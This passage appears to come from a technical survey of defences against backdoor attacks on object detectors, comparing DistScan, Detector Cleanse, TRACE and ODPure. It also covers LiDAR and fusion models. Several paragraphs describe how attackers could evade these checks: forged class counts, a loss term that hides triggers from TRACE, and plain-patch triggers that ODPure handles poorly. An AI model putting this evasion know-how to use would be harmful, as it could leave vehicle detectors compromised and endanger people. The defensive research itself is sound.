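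DistScan runs the detector on clean images and collects the candidate boxes before NMS. It discards those with a confidence below 0.0005 and calculates the share $q_c$ of the rest that belongs to each class $c$. It then compares these shares with the class shares $p_c$ in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \frac12\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac12\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}, \qquad m_c=\frac{p_c+q_c}{2}$$

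Suppose 70% of the annotated objects are cars, 20% are people and 10% are cyclists. If the candidate boxes split 68%, 21% and 11%, $D$ is about 0.0003. If they split 50%, 40% and 10%, as they might after an attack that makes the model label cars as people, $D$ is about 0.025. DistScan flags the model if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

To run DistScan, the defender needs the detector's candidate boxes, a small set of clean images and the class counts of the training data, but not the model weights. For Faster R-CNN, DistScan uses ten cropped objects per class, or 800 for COCO. Processing them should take a few minutes at most on a graphics card.

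Wang and colleagues tested 216 backdoored and 72 clean models on VOC and COCO. They compared DistScan with ODSCAN and with a method from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), which looks for disagreement between the two stages of a two-stage detector. Each row of the table shows how many of 36 backdoored models each method flagged.

| Attack | Detector | DistScan | Stage disagreement | ODSCAN |
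|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | YOLOv5 | 36 | – | 0 |
| SPONGE | Faster R-CNN | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| BLINDING | YOLOv5 | 36 | – | 0 |
| BLINDING | Faster R-CNN | 34 | 24 | 0 |
| BadDet, global misclassification | YOLOv5 | 33 | – | 0 |
| BadDet, global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 33 | 31 | 0 |

DistScan's only false alarm was on one of the 18 clean YOLOv5 models for COCO in the BLINDING test. The stage-disagreement method flagged 15 of 36 clean models in the global misclassification test, so its 31 detections there are weak evidence that it can identify backdoored models.

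DistScan's results are strong but probably optimistic. In the main tests, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing, although they also describe setting it using only honest models. With 18 honest models per setting, even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Accuracy is also sensitive to the confidence cut-off. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, it fell from 95% to 68% when the cut-off was raised from 0.0005 to 0.001.

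The backdoors in this test were also extreme, because Wang and colleagues kept only models whose mAP fell below 0.05 on triggered images. On another set, which included BadDet's three other attacks and both YOLOv8 and DETR detectors, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87. ODSCAN's was 0.58, little better than chance, although Cheng and colleagues had reported good results for it on BadDet. Wang and colleagues explain that ODSCAN searches with patches of one solid colour, so it can't reconstruct a chessboard pattern. A scanner's results may therefore depend heavily on which triggers a test uses.

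The class counts can also be unreliable. A malicious supplier who provides them with the model could adjust them to match the backdoored detector. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data could have a similar problem, because the counts would include the false labels. DistScan also ignores box size, so it would probably miss a resizing attack such as ShrinkBox, which leaves every class label unchanged.

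### Checking each image

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, the first defence made for detectors, in 2022. It tests each predicted box separately, which avoids the averaging problem. The defender blends 100 crops of clean objects into the box, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the resulting predictions. If the average for any box is too far above or below normal, the defender rejects the image. Very low entropy suggests that a trigger is holding the prediction at one class, while very high entropy suggests that a trigger is cancelling the features of a real object.

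The method needs the detector's class probabilities but not its weights. It also needs a few clean objects, which may come from another dataset. An image with eight boxes could require 800 extra runs.

In a test with 500 clean and 500 poisoned VOC images, Detector Cleanse missed about 13% of the images with an appearance trigger, 15% with a regional misclassification trigger and 18% with a disappearance trigger. It falsely rejected almost 5% of the clean images. These rates are double those in the paper, which appear to be shares of all 1,000 images because they and the accuracy add up to 100%. If the STRIP figures were calculated the same way, the adapted STRIP missed at least 60% of the poisoned images and rejected 10% of the clean ones.

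Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem on the road. If a check wrongly flags 2% of clean images and the camera delivers 10 images a second, the check would raise 600 × 0.02, or 12, false alarms a minute.

Suppose a trigger is in view for five seconds in 100 hours of driving. The check processes 3.6 million images and raises about 72,000 false alarms. If it detects 90% of the triggered images, it also raises 45 correct alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,600 is real, so the vehicle can't brake for every alarm. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help only a little, because errors on consecutive images are not independent. A 2% false-alarm rate is much easier to accept for ODSCAN or DistScan, which check each model once.

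### TRACE: changing the scene

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which uses one test for false objects and another for missing objects. TRACE needs only the detector's outputs and some public images.

TRACE's first test faintly blends different backgrounds into the image. A detector's confidence in a real car changes with the background because it depends partly on the surroundings, but its confidence in a phantom person hardly changes because it depends almost entirely on the trigger. TRACE therefore treats a detected object as suspicious if the detector's confidence in it varies very little. Confidence in stop signs is also stable because they look alike, so TRACE leaves out objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class.

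This test can't find a vanished object, which has no confidence score. The second test therefore pastes stop signs at many positions in the image. On a clean image, the detector finds them almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, their confidence drops sharply. When a sign covers the trigger completely, its confidence recovers, and the hidden object may reappear. Large variations are therefore suspicious in this test. The final score is

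$$T = \sigma(V_{\text{sign}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}})$$

where $V_{\text{sign}}$ measures the variation in the second test, $V_{\text{background}}$ is the lowest variance of any object in the first, and $\sigma$ maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. TRACE flags the image if $T$ is above a threshold.

The table gives AUROC for a YOLOv5 trained on COCO. Here, AUROC compares triggered with clean images rather than backdoored with honest models.

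| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet, appearance | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| BadDet, disappearance | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| BadDet, regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| BadDet, global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Luo and colleagues' attack on any object | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Two ordinary objects as the trigger | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
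| Detector Collapse, disappearance version | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

TRACE did best on the whole-scene attack that ODSCAN missed entirely. It did worst when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, with an AUROC of only 0.75 on Faster R-CNN.

Zhang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but AUROC can be used to roughly estimate how many triggered images a detector catches at a chosen rate. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with 2% false alarms catches about 40% of triggered images at an AUROC of 0.90, about 73% at 0.97 and about 14% at 0.75. A vehicle processing 10 images a second would thus miss many triggered images and still get 12 false alarms a minute.

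They don't give a time per image either. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, or about 80 extra runs of the detector. At the 5.1 milliseconds measured for YOLOv5 in the Detector Collapse study, these runs would take 0.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for 10 images a second on one graphics card.

An attacker who controls training can also try to evade TRACE by adding a loss term that makes clean and triggered images respond alike to both tests. For the disappearance attack, TRACE's AUROC was 0.85 and the attack's success rate was 89% when this term had a very small weight. A moderate weight lowered the AUROC to 0.58 and the success rate to 75%. An attacker would probably accept this 14-point drop to become almost undetectable, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that evading TRACE makes the attack much less successful.

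### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

A vehicle that rejects an image still needs to detect what is in front of it. ODPure, by Zeng and colleagues, instead tries to destroy the trigger and recover the correct detections.

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each.
2. An image-generating model restores each copy. It has learned what natural images look like, so it tends to rebuild a blurred car but not a blurred chessboard patch.
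3. The detector runs on all 45 restored copies, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It discards boxes without enough similar ones nearby, with a minimum of ten, and keeps the most confident box in each group.

A pedestrian hidden by a trigger can therefore reappear if the damage disables the trigger in about ten copies, and a phantom object remains only if it is still detected in about as many.

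ODPure needs neither the detector's weights nor any training data. Zeng and colleagues tested it on misclassification, disappearance and appearance attacks with three triggers: a chessboard, a Poké Ball sticker and a plain white patch. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO in per cent.

| Attack | Detector | Chessboard, no defence | Chessboard, ODPure | Poké Ball, ODPure | White patch, no defence | White patch, ODPure |
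|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 94.6 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 95.0 | 62.3 |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 91.9 | 16.3 | 34.9 | 91.1 | 70.9 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 96.1 | 56.4 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 86.6 | 38.5 |
| Appearance | YOLOv5 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 88.2 | 57.0 |
| Appearance | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 92.6 | 51.2 |

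When the trigger was a chessboard, ODPure removed every phantom object and most false labels, but a quarter of the hidden objects stayed hidden. The perfect result on phantom objects may be partly due to the smaller trigger, which was 15 pixels wide in that attack and 29 in the other two.

The white patch is much harder to defend against because it has no fine detail for blur or noise to destroy. According to the paper's text, ODPure reduces the success of such attacks by more than 60%, but the paper's results show reductions of only 22 to 56%. On VOC, the white patch still changed the class of 73% of objects on Faster R-CNN. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a plain trigger, as Luo and colleagues did, and doesn't need to control training.

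Real objects could cause a similar problem. A model that restores natural images should rebuild an umbrella or a mug along with everything else, so ODPure may do little against CIS-BA or DETOUR. Zeng and colleagues did not test it against either attack or against Detector Collapse.

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so one second of driving at 10 images a second would take two and a half minutes to process. Zeng and colleagues expect faster generators to shorten this, and suggest using the current version for offline audits and for cleaning datasets. ODPure raises no alarms, but its restoring model can still alter or lose real objects. In the misclassification test with YOLOv5 on COCO, ODPure raised mAP on triggered images from 0.4 to 52.0, close to the 52.8 on clean images.

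ODPure has to process every image for as long as the detector is in use, because it leaves the backdoor in the model. Removing the backdoor requires changing the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, but fine-tuning left BadDet's appearance and disappearance attacks largely intact.

### LiDAR and fusion models

None of these defences has published results for a LiDAR or fusion detector. *CloudFort* (2024) defends against backdoors in point clouds, but only for classifiers. It divides the cloud into regions, classifies several partial versions and combines the answers, so that a trigger confined to one region can't determine the result. *Mirage* points out that this requires a single decision per cloud. A detector would return a different list of boxes for each partial version, so the defence would have to match the boxes across versions before combining them, as ODPure does for images.

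*Mirage* also argues, without testing this, that other point-cloud defences would transfer badly to driving scenes. Methods that screen training data usually look for samples with unusual internal features. In a driving scene, the trigger is a small part of the cloud, and it is unclear whether the "sample" should be the frame, the object or the box. Filters that remove stray points were made for clouds of a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has about 100,000. They also endanger pedestrians by removing some of the few points that represent them. With the LiDAR assumed earlier, a pedestrian 30 metres away returns about 39 points, and a filter that randomly drops half of them leaves about 20.

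*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) tested nine defences against adversarial examples on LiDAR detectors, including rotating the scene, rounding the coordinates and removing outlying points. Adversarial examples often depend on the exact position of points. A solid trigger, such as a cargo bag on a roof, remains recognisable after the scene is rotated, so a defence's success against adversarial examples is weak evidence that it would work against backdoors with such triggers.

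A simpler check, which none of the defences above uses, should work against attacks that delete boxes. A developer could run a detector trained on separate, trusted data over the new training set and list every confident detection that has no box in the labels. For the roof attack with 520 poisoned frames among about 3,700, the list should contain nearly 1,400 unboxed cars if each frame has four cars and two-thirds of those in poisoned frames lack a box. A trusted detector that reports one false car in every ten frames would add only about 370 entries. With 65 poisoned frames, however, the list would contain about 170 unboxed cars and some 325 false detections, and the reviewer would have to notice that many of the real cars carry the same object.

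The trigger might cause the trusted detector to miss some cars, but the detector could also expose the unboxed fake cars in the second version of that attack. A related check could catch resizing attacks in LiDAR data, because a shrunken box leaves many of the car's points outside. Neither check would work against *Mirage*, because its boxes are all correct. However, its digital clusters contain unrealistically many points at long range.

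Image defences are harder to apply to fusion models. If TRACE blends a new background into the camera image, the point cloud still contains the old scene, so a clean input could also produce unstable detections. ODPure could clean the image before fusion, but BadFusion's trigger is a patch of plain colour, the kind of trigger ODPure handles worst. ODPure would also have no effect on MOBA's plate, which triggers the backdoor through the point cloud.
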